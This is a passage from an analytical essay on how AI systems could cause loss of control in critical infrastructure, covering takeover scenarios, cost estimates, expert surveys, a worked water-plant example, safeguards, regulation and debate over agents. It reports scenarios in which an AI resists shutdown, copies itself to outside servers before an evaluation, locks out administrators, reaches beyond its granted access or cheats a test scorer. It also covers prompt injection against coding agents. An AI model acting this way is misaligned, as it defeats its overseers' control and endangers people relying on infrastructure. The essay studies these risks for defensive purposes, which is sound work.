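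The system would not need to escape if its owners released it voluntarily. They might do so because it would earn them more money, because a competitor had already released one, or because they trusted it. Some might even think it wrong to keep it confined. A confined system could still end up in charge if people got used to following its advice. This part of Sotala's account has held up well, since organisations do widen access for money and convenience.

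Having many routes to catastrophe raises the total risk, but by less if the routes share an assumption. Suppose there are six routes, each with a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 26%. Suppose instead that all six require an AI with long-term aims of its own, that the chance of anyone building one is 20%, and that each route then has an independent 25% chance. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the total falls to about 16%, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 20%. A critic of Sotala should therefore look for an assumption that all the routes share.

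In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger sorted several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI has become. They found that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels. Some could happen before an AI starts improving itself, some while it is breaking out of its confinement, and others only after it has taken over and begun to pursue its goals. A faulty grid controller fits the earliest stage and requires none of the elements that Bostrom's story adds. The classification also implies that evidence about grid controllers is of little use for judging the later stages.

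*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, lists organisational failure as a source of catastrophe alongside malicious use, competition and rogue AI. It gives an example from OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to produce text that people liked. A programming change reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever people disliked most. Training continued while the researchers slept, and by morning the model was producing obscene text.

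The mistake was easy to make, but it did no harm because the model could only write. The same mistake could cause a catastrophe if somebody connected the model to dangerous equipment without first checking how it behaved. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as evidence that serious organisations make errors this large. Competition makes such errors more likely, because companies in a hurry tend to skip the checks.

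### A slow build-up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. The decisive kind is a takeover like the one Bostrom describes. In the accumulative kind, many lesser harms, such as manipulation, insecure networks and economic disruption, gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed. Gradual disempowerment is similar to accumulative risk but doesn't require a collapse.

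In the model of two dependent networks, a small further loss could bring down both networks if they had already lost many nodes. Someone who examined only that last loss would badly misjudge the cause of the collapse.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also considers it most likely that loss of control will emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence over social and economic decisions. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes several possible disasters and adds a "hot mess", in which AI turns out very badly with no single event to blame. Its author guesses that if highly advanced AI turns out badly, it will happen this way.

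Accounts of a slow catastrophe fit ordinary experience better than accounts of a one-week takeover, but they are harder to test, because almost any bad news about AI can count as part of the build-up and no single event would prove them wrong. They also need an explanation for why people with years of warning failed to fix the problems.

### Twelve disasters with a price

Stix and colleagues checked how often anyone describes such an outcome in detail. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control that explained how the outcome came about. Only 12, the eight "bounded" and four "strict" ones mentioned earlier, were specific enough for them to estimate a cost. These are some of their estimates:

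| Scenario | Estimated cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| An AI steals money and bribes people to approve its work | $3 billion | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes many Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| AI systems impose long blackouts in Europe and the United States | $2.3 trillion | Bounded |
| A security AI locks administrators out of critical systems | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
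| An engineered pandemic kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | Strict |

A November 2025 paper puts the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, adapted from the level at which American officials treat a data attack as a national event. It lists no real incident above that line. The CrowdStrike outage cost large American companies alone $5.4 billion, well above that line. The faulty file that caused it involved no AI agent, so ordinary software has already done damage on the scale of the least costly scenarios of bounded loss of control.

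The scale works less well at the top, where it puts extinction at only four and a half times the cost of the pandemic, even though the pandemic leaves more than five billion people alive to rebuild and have children. The graph plots severity against how hard the harm is to interrupt, but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so all 12 points must lie on one diagonal line. They acknowledge that the method is experimental.

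### Locked out by a security system

The $13.3 trillion scenario, by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND, is close to the danger examined here. In it, an AI system for cyber-security at first greatly reduces the number of incidents, and by 2027 organisations in many sectors are using it. In 2028 it begins to pursue perfect security. It floods staff with alerts, acts without waiting for them, and classifies their slowness as a risk. It therefore restricts their access and locks out administrators.

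When staff try to shut the system down, it treats this as an attack and takes away more of their access privileges. Operations at hospitals, ports and banks slow drastically. People eventually pull machines offline, but the AI is hard to remove because it has embedded itself in backups and in firmware, the basic software built into devices. Few people can do the repairs, many records are inaccessible, and the United States asks other countries for help.

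The story is a case of specification gaming, because the AI is doing a version of its job and nobody means any harm. The story's opening is believable. The CrowdStrike outage spread so widely because many organisations had given one security product deep access to their machines. There are also good reasons to design security software to block users and resist being switched off, since attackers try to disable it.

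The middle steps of this scenario are less plausible. Administrators in many sectors would have to lose access at nearly the same time, because otherwise the first hospital to be locked out would warn the rest. The system would also need to install itself in firmware, which goes well beyond scanning for intruders. If neither happened, the result would be closer to the CrowdStrike outage, which was mostly over within five days.

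Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of a lockout by comparing it with two hurricanes. Hurricane Maria did damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's annual output in 2017. The same share of American output would be $25.4 trillion. A similar calculation for Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, gives $1.28 trillion, and the average of the two is $13.3 trillion. Maria accounts for most of that average, but it tore down power lines and roofs, which a lockout would leave intact. The Sandy figure is probably the better guide, and it is still more than 200 times the CrowdStrike estimate.

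In Kalra and Boudreaux's blackout scenario, power companies give control of much of the grid to AI systems pursuing the wrong target. The systems cut off customers to keep supply and demand in balance. People buy batteries, charging them adds to demand, and the blackouts get longer. Some of the systems then block human intervention. The AI has to do less in this scenario than in the lockout, because an ordinary shortage keeps making the problem worse.

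### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable AI system has, or could get, enough access and resources to cause loss of control once something triggers it. People could create this state by deploying the system in a critical setting with broad permissions. The system could also create it, for example by exploiting software flaws to get resources it was not meant to have.

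The initial failure could come from misalignment or from a pure malfunction, in which the system stops working as intended. One example of a malfunction comes from the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to, a model explained the word "distribute" instead. The string was so rare in training that the model had never learned how to handle it. Giving the model better goals would not have prevented this error. An AI agent in a control room could similarly mishandle a rare fault code.

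Stix and colleagues conclude that unless the chance of a spark is zero, every deployment is "a roll of the dice", and that most paths eventually lead to loss of control. This holds if the risk stays constant. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one such event is about 39% over 50 years and keeps rising towards certainty. But if engineers halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total chance never reaches 2%. The long-term risk therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than new deployments add danger, which Stix and colleagues don't try to measure.

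A pure malfunction seems more likely to cause a bounded disaster than a permanent one. A system that produces nonsense when it reads a fault code could black out a region, but it would have no reason to stop engineers from restoring the power. For the harm to become permanent, something must keep working against the people trying to repair it. That could be a persistent AI or perhaps an irreversible process that the AI started.

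### The authorised system that drifts

In a June 2026 paper from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, Bollinger and colleagues describe two ways of losing control of an AI system, which differ mainly in how the system gets its access. They call the first the power-seeking agent. In their example, an agent inside an AI company recognises that an upcoming evaluation may lead to it being modified or shut down. It obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate, copies itself to outside servers, and later pays for more computing power with rewards for finding software flaws. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere.

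In the other threat model, "institutional compromise", an AI system causes harm without any escape or theft. A defence ministry puts the system in charge of military supplies and gives it access to stock records, purchasing, transport and budgets. The system pursues efficiency, begins to reroute supplies based on its own assessment of threats, and gives explanations that satisfy whoever asks. Over six months, the ministry comes to depend on its decisions. When fighting starts, forward positions are short of supplies, and the supply arrangements are too complicated to undo quickly.

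Bollinger and colleagues argue that this could happen with the abilities AI systems already have. The ministry gives the system the access that the power-seeking agent has to steal. Present systems can already make operational decisions and justify them convincingly, and staff who find a system useful tend to check it less. Bollinger and colleagues cite a small precedent, the Amazon agent that deleted and rebuilt a live system, and say the military case differs in scope and stakes rather than capability.

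The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of people using AI. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which a system pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight, between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose almost fivefold, though some of the rise may come from more people using agents. The incidents amount to about 0.4% of the transcripts, but this isn't the rate in normal use, because people are more likely to share a strange conversation than a dull one.

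The claim about capability is convincing but limited. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues instead that loss of control does require artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The disagreement is partly about what "loss of control" means, because a system that quietly ruins a supply chain can still be switched off. Scope and stakes also account for most of the difference between a disaster and a 13-hour outage. In the ministry scenario, soldiers must go short of supplies for months without anyone complaining loudly enough, or the shortage must stay hidden until the fighting starts. Either could happen, but both depend on failures in the ministry as well as in the AI.

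One kind of failure can also turn into the other. If the supply system began acquiring outside computing power without approval, it would become a power-seeking agent with a ministry's access. Bollinger and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet make that change by themselves. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into another company. They were trying to fool a scorer rather than gather resources, but they showed several of the skills that the change would require.

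### What experts and laboratory staff expect

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over the years to 2030 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. If organisations carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical, affordable precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and the estimate for misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%.

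"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A financial loss about 19 times the CrowdStrike estimate would qualify even if no one died. Both RAND infrastructure scenarios would therefore count as catastrophic, although Stix and colleagues class them as bounded.

The 18 risks also shouldn't be combined as if they were independent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this because the risks are likely to be connected. For example, a single AI-assisted cyber-attack could count under several headings. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely by 2030. On the experts' figures, the combined chance is at least 21.5%, but the survey doesn't show how much higher it is.

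Forecasts of much worse events are far lower. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as the death of about 800 million people, at between 0.01% and 0.35%. They also cite a tournament in which subject experts put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, while forecasters chosen for their past accuracy put it at about 0.4%. A quoted percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which disaster it refers to.

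On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

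The Delphi survey took place about a year earlier, so its experts could not take those tests into account. The employees' fears are evidence that the makers of highly capable systems have trouble containing them, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after a system escaped its makers' control. An engineer can know a model well without knowing how a power grid fails or how a population survives without power.

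### From collapse to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki make the most careful case that infrastructure collapse alone doesn't show that humanity would go extinct. They describe how a local fault might become a global catastrophe. The fault spreads through services that depend on one another, and the damage then hampers the response, as when a communications failure delays the crews who would repair it. Governments may still have engineers and equipment but be unable to get them where they are needed. At each point, spare capacity or an independent supplier might stop the process.

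Even a global catastrophe would have to become permanent to count as what they call an existential outcome. They name three such outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Their accounting can be written as

chance of an existential outcome = C × (1 − R) + G

where C is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, R is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if one happens, and G is the chance of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe, for instance by gradual disempowerment. If C were 10% and R were 99% (both invented), the first part would come to 0.1%. Someone who argues only that C is large has therefore done half the work, because the answer depends just as much on R.

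After Hurricane Maria, parts of Puerto Rico had no electricity for months, which gives a rough idea of what people can survive. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in a population of about 3.3 million, or roughly 0.09%. The same rate worldwide would mean more than seven million deaths, a catastrophe that over 99.9% of people would still survive. A worldwide collapse would probably kill a much larger share, since Puerto Rico received food, fuel and repair crews from outside. But people live in very different places, and some communities already manage with little electricity, so anyone who argues that a collapse would cause extinction has to explain why people everywhere would die.

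Few writers describe how an infrastructure failure could lead to human extinction. Stix and colleagues suggest that extinction scenarios involve too many unknowns to describe clearly, and that there may be few ways to reach that outcome. Neither of the infrastructure scenarios whose costs they estimated ends in extinction. Of the four scenarios that do, the most detailed is *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. That AI deliberately tries to kill everyone, which a faulty grid controller would not do.

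Present systems don't behave like that either. In the LessWrong discussion of *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, one participant notes that when a current model fails at a task, the failure is usually still related to the task. The incidents of July 2026 fit this description, as the agents were trying to complete or cheat on a test. Another participant nevertheless thinks events are basically following the story of *AI 2027*.

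When asked for details, defenders of the extinction argument reply that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a champion without being able to predict the moves, and that people might likewise be unable to foresee how a far more intelligent system would defeat them. They are right that the lack of a specific plan doesn't prove safety. But chess champions have a long record of beating weak players in games where both sides start with equal pieces, and there is no such record for an AI against humanity. The reply also works only if the AI is both far more capable than people and working against them, and an accident at a poorly supervised utility would not establish either condition.

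In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience that restricts what an AI could attack, because an emergency plan that begins after control is lost would come too late.

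## Safeguards for AI in infrastructure and what they cost

A water company can decide what an AI agent is allowed to access, how equipment responds when the agent is wrong, and whether staff can still run the plant without it. It has little influence over how capable next year's AI models will be or how their developers train them. Most of the useful safeguards predate concerns about AI. They address different parts of the risk argument, and all have downsides.

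| Safeguard | Premise it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The system has wide access | Staff must work out exactly what the task needs |
| Separated networks | The system has wide access, and faults spread | Data moves less freely, and suppliers can't make repairs from a distance |
| Reversible actions | People notice errors too late | Slower changes and more spare capacity |
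| Staged roll-out | The system does unwanted things, and faults spread through many copies | Savings arrive months later |
| Independent physical protection | People miss errors altogether | Devices to buy and test, and some needless stops |
| Practised manual fallback | Stopping the system is slow or costly | Training, old controls to maintain, and days without the system |

Least privilege is the security rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Physical protection can prevent harm from an error that nobody notices, though it doesn't help anyone notice the error.

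### An agent that runs four pumps

Suppose a treatment plant pumps drinking water up to a tank on a hill, from which it runs down to the town's taps. The tank holds 4,000 cubic metres, and the town uses about 400 an hour. Each of the plant's four pumps can deliver 200 an hour. Electricity is cheaper at night, so the company wants an AI agent to decide when the pumps run. (All the figures for this plant are invented.)

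The agent needs to read the tank level, the flow and the price of electricity, and to set the speeds of four pumps. It doesn't need the valves, the chlorine dose, the alarm settings or the staff accounts, so the company doesn't give it access to them. The company also limits it to one change per pump every 15 minutes, or 384 changes a day.

The model probably runs in a distant data centre, so the company can't isolate the plant completely. But it can set the plant to send out its readings and accept only four numbers in return, each between 0 and 100. A small program at the plant discards anything else. If the connection fails, the old controller takes over, starting the pumps when the tank is low and stopping them when it is full.

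A pump setting is easy to reverse, but the town keeps using water in the meantime. If the agent wrongly stops all four pumps, a full tank runs dry in ten hours and a half-full one in five. Keeping the tank at least half full therefore gives staff five hours to fix the mistake, though it also means buying some electricity at the higher price. Sudden changes in pump speed can burst a main, which is harder to undo, so the motors should change speed gradually whatever the agent requests.

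The physical protection is two float switches, which electricians wire directly to the motors so that no software can change them. One stops the pumps before the tank overflows. The other disconnects the agent, runs three pumps at full speed and phones the engineer on call if the water falls to just below the halfway mark.

Suppose the agent wrongly lets the tank drain twice a year. The lower switch fails to start the pumps one time in 100, and the engineer fails to act in time one time in 20. If those failures are unrelated, the town runs out of water about once in 1,000 years (2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001 times a year). But they may be related. If the same float starts the pumps and calls the engineer, a stuck float will neither start the pumps nor call her. She might then fail to act in time in half of these cases, and the town would run out of water about once a century. A separate float for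 the alarm would be worth the money.

The company first lets the agent advise, then gives it control of one pump, then of all four. A three-month trial has a 95% chance of exposing a fault that appears once a month on average, but only about a 2.5% chance of exposing one that appears once in ten years. A company with twenty such plants could also leave ten of them on the old controller permanently. It would give up half the savings, but no fault in the agent could then stop more than half the plants.

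Once a month, the staff run the plant for a day without the agent. This costs about 3% of the savings and shows whether the fallback still works. It also makes it practical for the company to switch the agent off on a fairly weak suspicion.

### What can still go wrong at the plant

The agent can do harm without breaking any of these limits. If electricity is most expensive in the early evening, an agent that minimises the bill will tend to let the tank fall almost to half full by the end of that period. The old controller kept the tank nearly full, so if a large fire starts at eight o'clock, the town now has about half the water it used to have. No alarm has sounded, because the rules permit a half-full tank. The company could require a fuller tank in the evening, but only if someone anticipates this risk.

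The safeguards also weaken over time. A technician may forget to reconnect a float after a repair, or a manager may add the valves to the agent's permissions to save an engineer some trouble. Neither change would be noticeable on an ordinary day.

If an agent makes mistakes, the worst likely result is that a town loses water for some hours and is perhaps advised to boil it afterward, since dirt can get into pipes that lose pressure. Such an outage would be serious but local. An agent trying to escape its restrictions would be harder to guard against because it might find a flaw in the program that checks its four numbers, though it still could not move the floats.

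### How Google let AI control its cooling

Google has used AI in roughly this way to cool its data centres. In 2016, the company and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to staff. The operators learned some useful tricks from it, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether they could have the savings without the work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that by August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling at several sites itself. The operators had good reasons for asking, but Google gave the system control for the sake of convenience.

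Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data, predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system rules out combinations that would break its safety limits and picks the remaining one that should use the least energy. It sends these settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against separate limits before applying them.

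Gamble and Gao list eight layers of protection, including this double check. The system also estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. Software monitors the limits continuously, and the cloud system and the site stay in constant communication. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth handover to avoid sudden shocks to the equipment. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and an operator can override the AI or leave AI control at any time. Only this last layer depends on a person noticing that something is wrong, which is sensible because people are bad at monitoring reliable automation.

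The system initially improved cooling efficiency by 12% over past performance, and by around 30% after nine months. The earlier advisory system had saved about 40% of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The two figures may not be directly comparable, but Gamble and Gao say they gave up some savings by keeping the system within a narrower operating range for safety. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This is reasonable if the system first establishes a good record, though an organisation can also gradually loosen its limits this way.

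The case is encouraging, but Google's own staff wrote the account after only some months of direct control, and they don't report how often the AI broke a limit or how often operators stepped in. The system was also much simpler than today's agents. It made 12 decisions an hour using a fixed set of controls, and it could not write a program or send an email. Its temperature readings could be false, but they could not contain hidden instructions, as the text a language-model agent reads can. Google's experience is therefore better evidence for narrow controllers than for language-model agents.

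### Two ordinary buildings

DeepMind and Google later tried a similar method outside data centres with Trane, a company that makes building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. In hours with similar weather and demand, the AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

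The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the results, such as water temperatures. The limits on actions are easy to enforce, because software can reject a forbidden setting. The limits on results depend on a prediction that may be wrong. The researchers therefore trained several neural networks and treated the spread of their predictions as a measure of doubt. For a result that must not rise above a limit, an action is acceptable only if

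average prediction + α × spread ≤ limit

where α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the cooling water must not get warmer than 8°C, and the networks predict 7.5°C on average with a spread of 0.3°C. If α is 1, the sum is 7.8 and the action passes. If α is 2, the sum is 8.1 and the controller rejects it. A higher α should mean fewer breaches, but it also rules out some actions that would have saved energy safely. In the tests, the AI kept within the limits on results most of the time, at a rate comparable to that of the ordinary controller.

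Writing down the limits was hard, even for Trane's engineers, who had long experience of cooling plants. A building manager could tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but could not easily list every unacceptable one in advance, let alone define them mathematically. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and some combinations left the AI with no permitted action. A water company should therefore expect its own first list to have gaps like the half-full tank.

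Testing was also difficult because the old controller had seldom varied its settings. A model trained on the controller's records could predict energy use accurately while ignoring the settings, which would make it useless for choosing them. Luo and colleagues caught this problem by altering one setting slightly, for example by raising the water temperature half a degree, and checking whether the model's predictions changed as engineers expected.

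It is unclear how widely such controllers are used now. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane tests as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting roll-out. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still describes Google's system in the present tense, but that is only weak evidence that it runs today. Reports on AI cooling often cite double-digit savings, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the figures aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

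### What the security agencies advise

Two official documents cover AI in places like the water plant. In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and seven other agencies from America, Europe, Canada and New Zealand published voluntary principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because they doubt that such models are reliable enough.

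"Safety" in that sentence means only physical safety, or protecting people, property and the environment from harm, so the sentence doesn't rule out every use of a language model near a pump. At the invented plant, deciding when to fill the tank mostly affects cost as long as the tank stays well stocked, but deciding what to do when it is nearly empty is a safety decision and is handled by a float switch. Elsewhere in the principles, the agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They place language models mainly in the business offices, working on data that the plant exports, and simpler predictive models closer to the machinery.

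Much of the remaining advice matches the plant's safeguards. The agencies want the plant to push data out to the AI system instead of giving it permanent access. They want operators to test a system on separate equipment first, and to set thresholds at which control returns to ordinary automation or to people. Staff should practise checking the AI's output by other means, including their own senses, since an engineer can often hear that a pump is running badly. Operators should ask suppliers for contracts that let them switch AI features off, which would help the utilities whose vendors had switched such features on without telling them. The agencies suggest that operators ask, before doing any of this, whether an older technology would do the job.

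The other document, guidance on AI agents that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies issued in spring 2026, is stricter about access. It says organisations should never give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also says they should put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

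Some of the detailed advice addresses failures described earlier. The system's designers or operators should decide, without the agent's input, which actions need a person's approval. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs of its actions, and a person should review any request to delete logs before it goes through. The agent's passwords should expire when the job is done, which would address cases like the weekend trial whose permissions nobody revoked. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and ask.

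The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks, but they also explain at length how to supervise high-impact actions, which organisations following that advice would rarely need to do. They presumably expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks, as some already have.

The pump agent could probably meet the 2025 principles if an engineer supervised it. Meeting the 2026 guidance would be harder, because few people would call running a town's water supply a low-risk task, even with narrow permissions. A company that wanted to follow both would use the language model to propose a pumping plan and have a simpler controller run the pumps.

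### Questions to ask before granting access

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research offer a checklist for companies to use before connecting an AI system. The company first assesses the deployment context by working out whether the setting is high-stakes, how the system could fail, and whether a failure could spread to other systems. If the remaining risks outweigh the benefits, the company should not deploy the system.

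The company next reviews the system's affordances. For each connection, it asks whether the task really needs it and what else the system could do with it. It asks the same about each permission, and also weighs how much granting it would reduce people's oversight. Stix and colleagues also ask whether the system could persuade a poorly informed employee to give it more access, a question that older security checklists don't contain.

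One demonstration of the method uses an assistant that answers email. It doesn't need to delete messages, because archiving clears the inbox just as well and is easy to undo. It doesn't need the internet either. It may need to attach files, but only from one folder that the user fills. It can read a version of the calendar that shows when the user is busy without saying why. None of these changes makes the assistant much worse at its job, so the first round of restrictions may reduce usefulness very little.

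Stix and colleagues accept that limiting a system's access also limits its usefulness, and they expect pressure to relax the limits to grow as systems improve. They also think that much more advanced systems might persuade people to lift the restrictions, or might find ways around them. They therefore want further safeguards to back up the checklist, including thorough testing, monitoring by both people and AI, and emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

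### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for AI in infrastructure, but the main ones don't apply yet. The Act treats certain AI systems as "high-risk", including safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

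These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date for infrastructure to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Utilities therefore have sixteen more months to install AI systems before the oversight rules apply.

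The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. A system has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only to improve performance, efficiency or automation. On that test alone, the pump agent would fall outside the high-risk rules, because the company bought it to save electricity. But the amended definition also covers components whose failure endangers health, safety or property, and an agent that can empty a town's tank might well qualify. The plant's float switches complicate the question, since the company could argue that they prevent the danger.

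The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which accompanies draft guidelines, gives examples of which AI systems are high-risk. They include a pressure sensor in a drinking-water system and a system that adjusts traffic lights. Software that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk. Neither is a supervised system that forecasts grid imbalances, because its link to any harm is indirect, though the Commission accepts that its errors could affect the grid's stability. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The Commission's approach exempts harmless forecasting tools from paperwork, but it does little about systems that cause damage through the people who trust their advice.

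American state laws require less. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which mainly protects people's freedom to use computing, requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk management policy, but doesn't forbid such control. California's Senate Bill 53, also from 2025, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models must identify, respond to and report, as Stix and colleagues note. Its duties fall on the model's developer rather than on, for example, a water company that connects the model to its pumps. Incident reports also come too late to prevent the incidents they describe, though they may help prevent later ones.

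### Whether to use agents at all

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, thinks safeguards like these are not enough and advises against using AI agents in critical infrastructure, national security or cyber-defence. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, showed that an attacker could turn coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against their users. They used prompt injection, hiding commands in software that the user had asked the agent to check for security problems.

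According to the institute, better training won't solve this, because the weakness lies in the basic design of language models. Restricting an agent's autonomy reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The institute also doesn't trust human approval as a remedy, because of automation bias and prompt fatigue.

This argument is strongest for agents that read material from outsiders, such as emails, websites or suppliers' documents. The pump agent reads little except numbers, so an attacker would have few places to hide an instruction. But if the job is only to read a few numbers and set four pump speeds, a much simpler program can probably replace the language model. The features that make an agent more useful than a simple controller, such as its ability to read a maintenance report or a storm warning, also expose it to planted instructions.

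Supporters of AI in infrastructure reply that refusing it also has drawbacks. MeriTalk reported that American energy officials at a November 2026 conference described a power grid under growing strain. Duane Verner of Argonne National Laboratory said that in demonstrations, a new AI model had done grid calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can now. That speed could let a grid operator examine many more possible breakdowns before a storm. Andrew McClure of the Department of Energy sees AI as a way to put more weight on offence after a long emphasis on defence. Attackers already use AI agents, and defenders without them might react too slowly to an overnight intrusion.

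Much of this benefit would survive AI Now's advice, because the institute objects to agents, not to forecasting, and a model can simulate a grid without operating its breakers. Defence is a harder case because speed matters most there. A company could let an agent search for intruders in copies of its records, with no ability to change the plant's controls, but it would lose some speed waiting for a person to respond to whatever the agent found.

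Direct control also saves money, if Google's and Trane's figures are a guide, but neither controller was a language-model agent. The fair comparison for a water company is therefore between an agent and a good conventional optimiser. Suppose the plant spends $500,000 a year on electricity for pumping. If an agent would save 10% and an optimiser 8%, the agent is worth an extra $10,000 a year. That gain would disappear if the agent raised the yearly chance of a $5 million loss of supply by 0.2 percentage points, and no three-month trial could measure a difference that small.
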